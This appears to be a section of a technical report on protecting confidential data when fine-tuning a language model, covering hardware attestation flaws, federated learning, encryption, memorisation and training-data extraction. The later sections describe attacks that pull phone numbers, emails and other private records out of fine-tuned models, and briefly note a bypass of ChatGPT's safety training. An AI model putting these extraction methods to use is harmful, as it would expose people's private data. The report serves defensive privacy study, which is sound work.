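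Two more attacks became public in November. XCA's *Mior* (2026) redirects the coprocessor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls, with much the same result as FABRICKED. *SKYFALL* recovers data that a confidential virtual machine leaves in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. AMD has released partial fixes for both. The Hacker News reports that AMD planned to send server makers the remaining platform firmware in November for SKYFALL and in December for Mior, with fixes for embedded chips to follow.

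Normally a customer can deal with such flaws by refusing any machine whose attestation shows old firmware. Shen and Qin showed that this fails on EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. Each Milan chip derives its signing key by repeatedly hashing a secret root seed, with fewer rounds for newer firmware. Hashing can't be reversed, so someone who steals an old key can't compute a newer one. But Shen and Qin extracted the root seed, using only software, and could then sign a report for any firmware version. An insurer using AMD hardware should therefore insist on a later generation.

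The connection between customer and machine is also vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker can let the customer verify a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

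Even without any of these flaws, the customer must trust several companies. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting to properties of large models, makes the typical assumptions that Intel's processor and Nvidia's GPU work as described and that nobody attacks the hardware physically. The customer must also trust the chip makers to guard their signing keys, the people who run the data centre, and whoever inspected the training program.

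Confidential computing is still worth having. If only a contract protects the data, a curious administrator at the provider could open the insurer's file. On a patched confidential machine, the administrator would need an unpublished flaw or physical access and some skill. This protects well against casual snooping and many intrusions, but much less well against a provider determined to get the data.

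### Federated learning

The insurer can avoid these problems by training on its own machines. But 5,000 reports may be too few for a good model, and other insurers with similar archives may be equally unwilling to share theirs. Federated learning lets them train one model together.

A coordinator, which might be an outside provider, sends the current model to every insurer. Each insurer trains it for a while on its own reports and returns only the changes to the weights, called an update. The coordinator averages the updates, usually counting those from insurers with more data more heavily, and sends out the improved model. This repeats until the model stops improving. If the insurers train an adapter, they need to exchange only the adapter's weights.

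The training data stays with its owner, but the updates sent to the provider can reveal it. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x, the list of numbers representing one token, by a matrix W to produce y. Training computes how the error would change with each element of y, and these values form a list g. The gradient used to update W then has the entry gᵢ × xⱼ in row i and column j, so every row is x multiplied by a single number. Anyone who sees the gradient for one token can therefore recover x, apart from its scale. In the model's early layers, x may be enough to identify the token.

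Text is harder to recover from real updates because they add up the gradients of many tokens. An attacker can still guess a text, compute the gradient it would produce, and adjust the guess until that gradient matches the update. Adapters make this harder. With a rank of 16, the gradient for the adapter's matrix A has only 16 rows, and each mixes the inputs from all of the roughly 500 tokens in a claims report. Training on many reports before sending an update mixes them further, but none of this guarantees that a report can't be recovered.

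Secure aggregation hides each participant's update from the coordinator. Suppose three insurers have updates u₁, u₂ and u₃. Each pair agrees on a secret random mask, which one insurer adds to its update and the other subtracts:

- Insurer 1 sends u₁ + m₁₂ + m₁₃
- Insurer 2 sends u₂ − m₁₂ + m₂₃
- Insurer 3 sends u₃ − m₁₃ − m₂₃

Each message looks random by itself. When the coordinator adds them up, the masks cancel and leave u₁ + u₂ + u₃, which is all it needs for the average. Practical versions also need a way to remove the masks of a participant who disconnects partway through.

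The coordinator still sees the total, and so does anyone who compares successive versions of the model. If two of the three insurers conspired with the coordinator, they could subtract their own updates from the total and recover the third insurer's. Secure aggregation therefore works better with many independent participants. An insurer training alone gains nothing from it, since the total would be its own update.

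### Modules that an owner can withdraw

Federated learning mixes everyone's contributions into the same weights, so a participant that leaves can't take its contribution back. *FlexOlmo* (2025) keeps contributions separate by having each data owner train its own expert in a mixture-of-experts model. A small component called a router selects which experts to use for each token.

FlexOlmo started with a public model of 7 billion parameters. Each data owner continued pretraining a copy on 50 billion tokens of its own data, without seeing any other owner's data. FlexOlmo then combined the trained parts, called experts, into a model with 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for any given token. An owner can withdraw by having its expert removed, and the rest of the model can still run.

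Experts trained in isolation may not work well together, so the method trains each one to coordinate with the others through the shared public model. The combined model averaged 47.8 across eight groups of tests with this training and 38.8 without it. An optional round of router training on stand-in data added about one point.

The team also trained ordinary mixture-of-experts models on pooled data. One that used the same computation as FlexOlmo, and half the data, averaged 46.3. Another that used all the data and twice the computation averaged 51.5. Keeping the data separate therefore reduced performance little or not at all at equal computation, but pooling it did better when the developers had enough computation to train on all of it.

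An expert is still a set of weights trained on confidential data, so whoever receives it can search it for records. Removing it from the shared model does not erase copies that others have made. The insurer also has far less data than the FlexOlmo owners. Its 5,000 reports contain about 2.5 million tokens, one twenty-thousandth of what each owner used, so a publisher or a hospital network would be a more realistic participant.

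### Computing on encrypted data

With homomorphic encryption, a provider can calculate with numbers it can't read. If it adds two encrypted numbers, it gets an encrypted sum that only the customer can decrypt. Multiplication works too, and training consists largely of additions and multiplications. The protection comes from mathematics rather than hardware, so an interposer, a device that intercepts memory traffic, would reveal nothing useful.

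Training a large language model under homomorphic encryption takes a great deal of computation, and *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, judged it impractical. The largest published attempt appears to be by Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, an open-weight model with one billion parameters, by dividing the work between customer and provider.

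At each layer, the customer encrypts the input and sends it to the provider, which multiplies it by the base model's public weights. The customer decrypts the result, adds the adapter's contribution and performs the steps that are poorly suited to encrypted computation, such as the softmax in the attention mechanism. It then encrypts the output for the next layer. The adapter never leaves the customer's machine, and the customer does only a tiny share of the computation. But the two sides must stay in contact throughout, exchanging ciphertexts more than four times the size of the data they encrypt.

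One training step on 16 tokens took 57 minutes and 38 seconds on a laptop GPU, or about 216 seconds per token. At that rate, a single pass through the insurer's 2.5 million tokens would take 17 years, and the insurer wants a model eight times as large. A data-centre GPU would be faster, and many machines could share the work. Frery and colleagues compared encrypted and unencrypted training for only five steps, and the error curves were nearly identical. Their longer runs of 2,500 steps tested the same reduced-precision arithmetic without encryption.

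Other researchers have removed the constant exchange of messages, but only for much smaller models. In *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the provider did all the training on encrypted data while the customer kept the only decryption key. The model was a two-layer version of BERT, an older kind of language model; Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers. A batch of 16 short texts took 650 seconds on an H200, a powerful data-centre GPU, compared with 5,238 seconds for the best earlier method on the same hardware. Average scores on three language tests were at most two points out of 100 below those from unencrypted adapter training.

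After this eightfold improvement, one pass over 5,000 texts of 128 tokens each would take about 56 hours. That might be acceptable for a small classifier that sorts claims into categories, but such a model could not draft a report.

Secure multi-party computation splits the data into random-looking shares and gives them to different companies, which compute together by exchanging messages. No company learns anything unless enough of them combine their shares. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) calls the overhead of fine-tuning language models directly this way prohibitive, mainly because of gradient computation and functions such as softmax. Its method adjusts only a set of numbers that accompanies each prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. This avoids computing gradients, but it is a more limited form of adaptation than the insurer's adapter.

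### What each method hides

| Method | What it hides | From whom | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Records, and the model during training | The provider's staff and software, unless they can attack the hardware | 11 to 13% slower on eight B200s, or 24% with 8-bit arithmetic |
| Federated learning | Raw records, though updates can reveal them | The coordinator and the other participants | Every participant must run its own training and exchange updates |
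| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Individual updates as well | The coordinator, unless it conspires with the other participants | Extra messages, and several independent participants |
| Modular training (FlexOlmo) | Raw records, but not the trained module | The other owners and whoever assembles the model | 50 billion tokens of training per owner, and a lower score than the best pooled model |
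| Homomorphic encryption | Records and adapter | The provider | 216 seconds per token for a one-billion-parameter model on a laptop GPU |
| Multi-party computation | Records | Each computing company, unless enough of them conspire | Prohibitive for ordinary fine-tuning |

These methods protect the records during training, but none of them stops the finished model from revealing its training data, because the model still learns from the same text. If ordinary training would cause the insurer's model to memorise a claimant's diagnosis, so would training inside a confidential machine or under encryption, and an employee might later get the diagnosis by asking the model for it.

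## How much of its training data a model stores

The insurer's adapter takes up 84 megabytes, about eight times as much as the text of its reports, but it isn't possible to tell from the file's size what it contains. Much of what an adapter learns is general, such as the usual order of a claims report or the insurer's preferred wording. An adapter memorises when its weights store information specific to particular training records, such as one claimant's diagnosis. Researchers can now measure memorisation in bits, so they can roughly estimate how much an adapter could memorise and how much it does memorise in ordinary training.

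### Counting memorised bits

A language model gives every text a probability, which is the product of the probabilities it gives to the tokens one after another. If p(x) is the probability of a text x, its codelength is

ℓ(x) = −log₂ p(x)

A text's codelength is roughly the number of bits a compression program would need to store the text using the model's predictions. Each halving of the probability the model assigns to the text adds one bit, so text that the model predicts well has a short codelength.

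A short codelength doesn't prove memorisation. As Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?*, a model asked for 2 to the power of 100 might give the right answer because it stored it or because it can do arithmetic. They therefore count only what a model has stored beyond general knowledge of how such data arise. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, apply this idea to adapters and define the memorised bits of x as

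m(x) = max(0, −log₂ Q(x) − ℓ(x))

Here Q(x) is the probability of the record x under the process that produced it. −log₂ Q(x) is the number of bits that someone who understands that process perfectly, but has never seen the record, would need to encode it.

Suppose the insurer gives each claimant a random four-digit code. Every code has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the reference codelength is 13.3 bits. If the trained model gives one claimant's true code a probability of 1 in 4, the codelength falls to 2 bits and the model has memorised 11.3 bits. If the model instead gives the code a probability of 1 in 50,000, the codelength is 15.6 bits, which is longer than the reference, so the formula's result is zero.

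Nobody knows Q for real claims reports, so both teams trained on random sequences instead. Tan and colleagues drew the 64 tokens of each sequence independently and uniformly at random from a list of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704. The sequences have no grammar to learn, and no sequence helps predict another. If a model can encode one in fewer than 704 bits, the saving must therefore come from storage. As a check, the team scored 1,024 random sequences that the adapters had never seen and found less than 0.25 memorised bits in each.

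### What an adapter can hold

In July 2026 Tan and colleagues reported how much information adapters can store when added to a frozen model with 2.2 million parameters. They trained each adapter on larger and larger sets of random sequences until the number of memorised bits stopped growing. A rank-16 adapter, for example, stored 620,000 bits with either 2,048 or 4,096 training sequences, and only slightly more with 8,192. The table gives their results after 256,000 training steps.

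| Trained weights | Trainable parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model (full fine-tuning) | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter, all layers | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Rank-5 adapter, MLP layers only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Rank-3 adapter, all layers | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| Rank-1 adapter, all layers | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Rank-8 adapter, attention layers only | 37,000 | 2.03 |

Attention layers combine information from different tokens, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately. At nearly the same size, the MLP adapter stored 50% more than the attention adapter. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, it stored more than four times as much. Tan and colleagues suggest that an MLP adapter can directly change the prediction at a given position, whereas an attention adapter has to work through averages over earlier positions.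 Practitioners often adapt the MLP layers to improve accuracy, which also lets the adapter store more confidential data.

These rates vary with training time and between experiments. The readings after 16,000 steps were 14 to 34 percent lower, and they were still rising slowly at the end. Morris and colleagues found about 3.6 bits per parameter in small models trained from scratch, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 for another family of models, which had to memorise random labels.

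### Room for the insurer's whole archive

The insurer's adapter has 42 million parameters, so at 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter it could hold 84 to 143 million bits. The 5,000 reports contain 10 million characters. A good language model can compress English to perhaps one bit per character, so the reports contain about 10 million bits of information. On these figures, the adapter has room for at least eight copies of all the reports. Even at 0.78 bits per parameter, it would have room for three.

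This is an upper limit extrapolated from much smaller models, and it is a poor guide to how much the adapter will actually store. The 3.4 figure comes from models with 2.2 and 8.1 million parameters. The largest model that Tan and colleagues tested had 1.5 billion parameters, while the insurer's has 8 billion. They also trained their adapters only to memorise. Three passes through the insurer's reports in batches of eight would take fewer than 2,000 steps, and much of that training would go into learning how to draft a report.

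Still, the insurer can't rely on the adapter being too small to store sensitive data. Even a rank-1 version, with about 2.6 million parameters, might hold half the archive. The most sensitive details need far less room. If a claimant's name and diagnosis took 50 bits, the names and diagnoses of all 5,000 claimants would fit into 250,000 bits. The risk depends on how much of the adapter's capacity is used during training and what data it stores.

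### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Tan and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. Both methods trained a rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B with three passes over the same 2,000 prompts. GRPO used eight generated answers to each prompt.

Most prompts contained a fictional personnel record and asked for a detail from it. A few asked for a secret code that appeared only in the training answer, so the model couldn't give it later unless the adapter had stored it. Both SFT and GRPO taught the model to answer the ordinary questions perfectly. SFT also stored 92 percent of the bits in two-digit secrets and 60 percent of those in eight-digit secrets, while GRPO stored none of either.

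SFT raises the probability of every token in the supplied answer, so it directly trains the model to produce the secret. GRPO uses the supplied answer only to score what the model generates, so it can't reinforce the secret until the model has generated it by chance. This never happened with the eight-digit numbers, which have 90 million possible values. Even for a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training set, at most 10 of the 1,536 generated answers were correct.

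This protects secrets that a model would never guess, but not answers it often produces by itself. When the model guesses correctly, GRPO reinforces the whole answer. In a separate test on three-digit addition, which the model could mostly do before training, SFT stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples and GRPO about 57. An insurer's model would often guess a common diagnosis correctly, but probably not a policy number.

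A model can also store the prompts it was trained on. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Barbero, Gu and colleagues found that a model trained with a different kind of reinforcement learning reproduced some of its training questions word for word. During training, the probability of the model producing some questions rose about a million times, from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. The method does not directly train the model to produce the questions, and the researchers could not explain the increase. If the insurer's prompts contain the facts of real claims, whether the model stores the prompts matters as much as whether it stores the answers.

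Many organisations use SFT first and then reinforcement learning, which doesn't erase what the model memorised during SFT. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes earlier work in which most data memorised during fine-tuning remained after reinforcement learning from human feedback, but models memorised little of the data used for the reinforcement learning itself.

Reinforcement learning may make stored secrets easier to extract. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) used GRPO to train three models on 1,052 harmless factual questions, then asked them for 200 email addresses of people at Enron, an energy company whose public emails were in the models' pretraining data. The share of addresses given correctly rose from 15.5 to 37 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 0.5 to 5 percent for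 the smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters. None of the models produced the invented addresses used as a control, so better guessing does not explain the increase. Zhang and Mireshghallah tested secrets from pretraining, but an insurer that trained a model on its reports with SFT and then used reinforcement learning to improve the model's drafts should check for the same effect.

A model can also memorise statements that were never in its training data. When a model reasons before answering, the training method GRPO usually rewards the whole response if the final answer is right, including any false statements in the reasoning. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) turned such statements into multiple-choice questions. Six models became on average 4.83 percentage points more likely to choose a falsehood after training had rewarded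 it, compared with 0.17 points for falsehoods that received no reward. The effect was almost the same when the model had retracted the statement in its reasoning. An insurer's model could therefore memorise an injury that it had wrongly attributed to a claimant during training.

### Repetition and the number of passes

Repetition is the best-known cause of memorisation. In the SFT experiment by Tan and colleagues, the adapter stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit secret that appeared once in the training set, 18.9 bits when it appeared four times and 23.8 bits when it appeared 16 times. The size of the dataset also matters. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) pretrained models on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens and inserted the same texts up to 256 times. The models memorised a text better when it made up a larger share of the training data. Memorisation of texts that appeared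 only early in training could fade.

Each pass over the training data repeats every example in it. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports near-perfect memorisation after 16 passes, whether the training set contained 200 examples or 3,200. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on at most 5,000 examples, the size of the insurer's archive. Word-for-word memorisation rose sharply in the first few passes, often before the models reached their best performance on new data.

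This complicates the usual way to prevent overfitting, which is to stop training when performance on held-out data is best. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that stopping there prevented much of the memorisation, which otherwise kept growing until about ten times as many passes through the data. But the benefit depended on the data. When the secret was the whole answer, memorisation rose mostly after the best stopping point, whereas in student essays with names and phone numbers scattered through them, it rose from the beginning. Claims reports are much more like the essays. A lower learning rate, meaning smaller adjustments to the weights at each step, also reduced memorisation in these experiments, even when the models fitted the training data equally well.

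### Rare details and model size

The details that make a record identifiable are often ones a model can't predict from anything else, so it can get them right only by storing them. In one of the models that Morris and colleagues trained on mostly English text, 17 of the 20 most memorised passages contained other languages. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage when given only its first token.

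Ustaomeroglu and colleagues showed that ordinary data can make a model memorise unusual examples more strongly. They hid about 20 examples with random four-digit numbers among 2,000 job applications that were otherwise easy to learn. The model memorised these numbers far more strongly than when it trained on the 20 examples alone. Performance on the easy examples kept improving, so training continued for several more passes, each of which reinforced the numbers. Adding ordinary claims to a dataset may therefore dilute an unusual one less than the insurer would hope. A good average score on held-out reports is also almost no evidence of whether the model has memorised the details of the one claimant with a rare disease.

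The same team proposes reducing memorisation by training two models on separate halves of the data and penalising the first whenever it predicts a token much better than the second does. In the test with rare numbers, this brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model with very little loss in performance. However, the final model learns from only half the data, and nobody has tested the method against an attacker who adapts to it.

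The evidence is mixed on whether larger models memorise more of their training data. Slack and Al Moubayed found that they do, while Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect when they stopped training each model at its best point. Differences in learning rates and stopping rules probably explain some of the disagreement.

Adapters seem to memorise less than full fine-tuning, which fits their smaller capacity. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on scientific papers that each appeared 20 times. After full fine-tuning, more than half of the texts the model generated were close paraphrases of training papers, but after adapter training almost none were. Wang and Li used adapters only on the attention layers, where Tan and colleagues measured the least storage. They also let the model write freely instead of asking it for a particular record.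 The insurer's adapter covers the MLP layers too, so this result should give the insurer little reassurance.

### When the secret is in the prompt

SFT usually trains a model to predict only the tokens of the answer, though the model also reads the prompt. *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an October 2026 study from OpenAI by Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, shows that the prompt's contents matter a great deal.

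The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, to sort bank customers' questions by topic. They added canaries to the training data, which are invented secrets used to test what a model later reveals. Each canary was a customer name with a four-digit reference code. The training answer always included the code, while the prompt showed it in some runs and replaced it with "[redacted]" in others. After fine-tuning, the researchers hid the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave each one. They converted the true code's rank into a score called exposure, which is 13.3 bits if the code ranks first and 1 bit if it ranks in the middle.

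The median exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances when the code was redacted from the prompt, but was still below 1.2 after 64 when the code was visible. The gap was even larger in a similar test with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads screenshots. Exposure reached the maximum with 4 appearances when the code was hidden, while 128 had little effect when it was visible. The model can answer correctly by learning to copy the code if it is in the prompt, but otherwise has to store the link between the code and the customer's name.

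For the insurer, this means that removing names and diagnoses from the prompts but not from the training answers could make the problem much worse, so they need to be removed from both. It also suggests that the parts of a report most at risk are those that appear only in the answer. A model that drafts reports from the facts of a claim can copy the claimant's name from the prompt, but the prompt may not include an adjuster's private view of who was at fault.

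Text in the prompt isn't completely safe, though. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries, with patients' names in the prompts but not in the answers. They then gave each model the text before a name and the name's first letter. A 1-billion-parameter model completed 91 names correctly, up from 25 before fine-tuning, but both totals included only 15 different names. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the total fell from 83 to 48. How often a name appeared explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the researchers could recover it.

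Memorization also depends on when a secret appears in training and how often other secrets appear. When Schwarzschild and colleagues moved the same eight appearances of each code from the first fifth of training to the last, the median exposure in a small Qwen model rose from 3.3 to 6.8. For GPT-OSS-20B, trained with a learning rate that shrank towards the end, late codes had lower exposure than early ones. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when every other code also appeared four times, but reached the maximum when the training set included codes with more appearances. Whether the insurer's model stores one claimant's secret may therefore depend partly on how often other claimants' secrets appear in its training data.

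## Recovering training records by querying the model

Extraction is the recovery of training records from a trained model. A model may have memorised a record, such as a claimant's diagnosis, without anyone being able to extract it. An attacker who can only query the model has to find a question that makes it produce the record. This can work even when nobody has tampered with the model or its data, although tampering can make it much easier.

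Early work focused on pretraining data. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, then used membership inference to pick out passages that probably came from its training data. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues recovered gigabytes of training text from several models and bypassed ChatGPT's safety training. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) review this work and apply similar methods to fine-tuned models.

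### What counts as recovering a record

Suppose one of the insurer's reports contains the sentence "Ms Keller slipped on wet tiles, broke her left wrist and settled for $18,400." A tester gives the model the text before this sentence and lets it continue ten times, with these invented results:

| Continuation | Times | Verbatim | Near-verbatim | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact sentence | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
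| The same, with "Ms." and "the wet tiles" | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with a settlement of $81,400 | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Keller received $18,400 after fracturing her left wrist in a fall." | 3 | No | No | Yes |
| Details of some other claim | 2 | No | No | No |

Verbatim recovery requires an exact match, so the tester would report a rate of 10 percent. Near-verbatim recovery allows a few tokens to differ, which raises the rate to 50 percent. Semantic recovery requires only roughly the same meaning, which raises it to 80 percent. None of these rates shows that the model revealed the true settlement in six of the ten attempts.

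The measured extraction rate depends on how the model chooses tokens and how closely its output must match the original. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. When the model always chose its most probable token, it reproduced 0.61 percent of the passages exactly and 1.62 percent with at most five tokens inserted, deleted or replaced. They also let the model choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, and counted any passage with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing. This raised the rates to 1.42 percent for exact matches and at least 2.57 percent for near-verbatim ones.

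Researchers measure semantic recovery by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. Barbero and colleagues estimate that comparing characters instead would have missed at least nine-tenths of the data they extracted. One generated maths question differed from the original mainly in its wrong answer options. It scored 0.986 by embedding but only 0.699 by string comparison, well below the usual threshold of 0.9. The changed numbers would hardly matter to a rival that wants training material. But a generated text can score high on semantic similarity and still get a personal detail wrong, such as Ms Keller's settlement. For personal details, it makes more sense to count how often the model gives the correct detail.

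A correct answer may also be a good guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, found that OLMo 2 32B correctly completed 7.54 percent of ten-token endings from its training data. It also completed 1.84 percent of comparable endings from articles written after its training, so about 24 percent of the apparent extractions were probably just predictable text. They propose scoring a suspected record against N similar records that the model has never seen. If k of those score at least as high, then

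p = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

If the insurer held back 199 reports and none scored as high as Ms Keller's, p would be 1/200, which is good evidence of memorisation.

Evidence that a model has memorised a record does not show that an attacker could extract it. If each query has a small probability q of producing the record, an attacker needs about 3/q queries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once, or 3,000 queries when q is 1 in 1,000. For Llama 3.1 70B, researchers found that a probability barely above 10⁻²⁷ could be enough to show that the model had memorised a passage from a book, but an attacker would need roughly 3 × 10²⁷ queries to extract it, which is impossible in practice. They therefore count memorisation as extractable only if a comparison indicates that the model memorised the text and the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of queries.

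### What the attacker can see and already knows

Someone using the insurer's drafting tool would normally see only text, but software that queries a model directly can often get token probabilities as well. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Li and Wang, 2025) found that 13 of the 14 language model providers it checked offered these probabilities or planned to. An attacker who has both the probabilities and the base model can see where fine-tuning changed the model's predictions. The insurer's base model is open-weight, so anyone can download it.

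Many experiments also give the attacker part of the record, such as everything in an email up to a phone number. A former employee, or a lawyer who received redacted claims reports in a lawsuit, is more likely to have this much of a record than a stranger is.

### How the main methods work

The simplest method is to give the model the known beginning of a record and let it continue. This rarely recovers a long passage. Li and Wang fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on a popular set of instructions and answers, then gave it 10,000 of the instructions. None of its responses matched the training answer exactly. But when they gave the model the correct text before each token in the answer, it predicted that token correctly 83 percent of the time.

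Small errors explain the difference. If each token independently had an 83 percent chance of being right, a 100-token answer would be entirely correct about once in 100 million attempts. An early mistake also changes the rest of the answer. A short secret has far fewer tokens to get wrong, so a model can leak a phone number even if it never recites a whole report.

Li and Wang's method, Differentiated Data Extraction, tries to correct the points where the model's output departs from the training text. It finds each token to which the fine-tuned model gave a probability below 0.8, substitutes the second most probable token and lets the model continue from there. It does the same with the base model. It then keeps two of the fine-tuned model's answers, the one most similar to the base model's answers and the one least similar to the fine-tuned model's other answers, because either may be closest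 to the training text.

The gain was modest. On a maths dataset, similarity to the true answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.390 with ordinary querying to 0.445. When the attacker had only a quarter of each question's words, similarity rose from 0.227 to 0.296. Using a different company's base model for the comparison worked almost as well. Li and Wang fully fine-tuned their models, so these results may not apply to an adapter like the insurer's.

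Another method needs no part of the record. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, start the model with a fragment too vague to suggest a topic and choose each next token using the score

(1 + β) log p(fine-tuned) − β log p(base)

β sets how strongly the comparison with the base model counts. When β is 1, the method ranks tokens by p(fine-tuned)² / p(base). If the fine-tuned model gives "claimant" a probability of 0.20 and "first" 0.30, and the base model gives them 0.01 and 0.30, this ratio is 4 for "claimant" and 0.3 for "first". The method favours "claimant" because fine-tuning made it much more likely.

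Brzozowski and colleagues tested adapters for four models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, with each adapter trained on artificial documents about one of five topics. An AI grader judged that the method recovered at least two specific details, such as drug names or vote counts, in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and topic. The method also repeatedly produced text mentioning Dr Elena Rodriguez, an expert invented by the AI that wrote the documents. She appeared in 25 to 56 percent of the training documents for four of the topics. An attacker who knew nothing about the insurer's reports would therefore be more likely to recover something that recurs in them, such as a confidential rule for settling claims, than one claimant's injury.

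Attackers can also generate many candidates and rank them. Al Sahili and colleagues gave GPT-Neo 1.3B, an older open model, the first 50 tokens of 1,000 pretraining passages and generated 20 continuations of each. The top-ranked continuation matched the original exactly for about 51 percent of the passages, although these came from a benchmark designed to be fairly easy. Ranking by more elaborate scores worked barely better than ranking by the model's own probability for each continuation. An attacker without another way to check the top guesses would have trouble knowing which to believe, since nearly half were wrong.

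### Phone numbers and email addresses from fine-tuned models

In December 2025, Al Sahili and colleagues reported how repetition affects extraction from small models fine-tuned with LoRA adapters. The training data consisted of 14,500 ordinary Enron emails and 2,000 target emails containing phone numbers. Each target email appeared one to five times. The attacker had the text before each number and saw only the model's most probable continuation. The table gives the share of phone numbers recovered according to how often the email appeared.

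| Model | Once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

These rates are alarming, but both models may already have seen some of the Enron emails in pretraining. The preceding text can also reveal the answer, for instance if it quotes an earlier message with the same number. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) re-examines leakage in 32 languages and attributes most of the apparent success to such cues in the prompt.

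*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (Wang and Asokan, May 2026) addresses part of this objection by also testing the models before fine-tuning. Diffusion language models can fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned two of them, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on 10,000 Enron emails. The attacker had a redacted copy of the emails and asked the model to fill the gaps. LLaDA recovered 40.5 percent of email addresses, compared with 1.4 percent before fine-tuning. Its rate for phone numbers rose from 0.3 to 28.9 percent, and Dream's reached 35.8 percent.

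The table compares the email results with those of LLaMA-2-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model trained on the same data.

| Model | What the attacker used | Email addresses recovered |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Text before the address | 35.9% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Text on both sides, with 16 ranked guesses | 49.9% |
| LLaDA-8B | Text before the address | 16.3% |
| LLaDA-8B | Redacted copy | 40.5% |
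| Dream-7B | Text before the address | 2.9% |
| Dream-7B | Redacted copy | 10.8% |

Diffusion models therefore made a redacted copy much more useful to an attacker, though they did not leak more overall. In a separate test on general text, with half of each passage missing, the models exactly reproduced fewer than 1 percent of passages. Further fine-tuning of LLaDA on general instructions reduced but did not eliminate leakage of email addresses, and phone numbers leaked about as much as before.

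Experiments on hospital records gave much less alarming results. When Szep and colleagues gave their models the text before a patient's name but not its first letter, a 1-billion-parameter model completed one name correctly both before and after fine-tuning. An 8-billion-parameter model completed 13 names before fine-tuning and 8 after. More elaborate prompts extracted somewhat more. The results probably differ from Enron's in large part because these models' training answers contained no names. The Enron experiments are the closer comparison for any detail that appears in the insurer's reports but not in its prompts.

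### Old secrets that become recoverable again

If the insurer later trains its model on other data, the old reports may seem to fade. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported in October that more fine-tuning can bring such data back. The researchers trained models on pairs of Enron names and email addresses, then on Wikipedia text, after which GPT-2 Medium gave 42 of 100 target addresses correctly. They then had the model generate likely addresses for various people, kept the 50 name-and-address pairs it ranked as most probable, and trained a new adapter on them. This raised the number of correct addresses to 63.

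Across six models the gain was 6 to 21 addresses. In two models it remained large even when the new training data included none of the target people or their addresses. A version of GPT-2 Medium that had never been trained on the target addresses got 13 right both before and after the same adapters were added, presumably because many addresses can be guessed from a person's name. The effect was much weaker for random pairs and nearly vanished when the researchers had explicitly trained the model to forget the targets.

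This attack requires fine-tuning the model and seeing its token probabilities, so an ordinary user of the insurer's tool could not carry it out. An employee with the adapter file could, and a customer whom the provider allowed to adapt the model further might be able to.

### What has happened to deployed models

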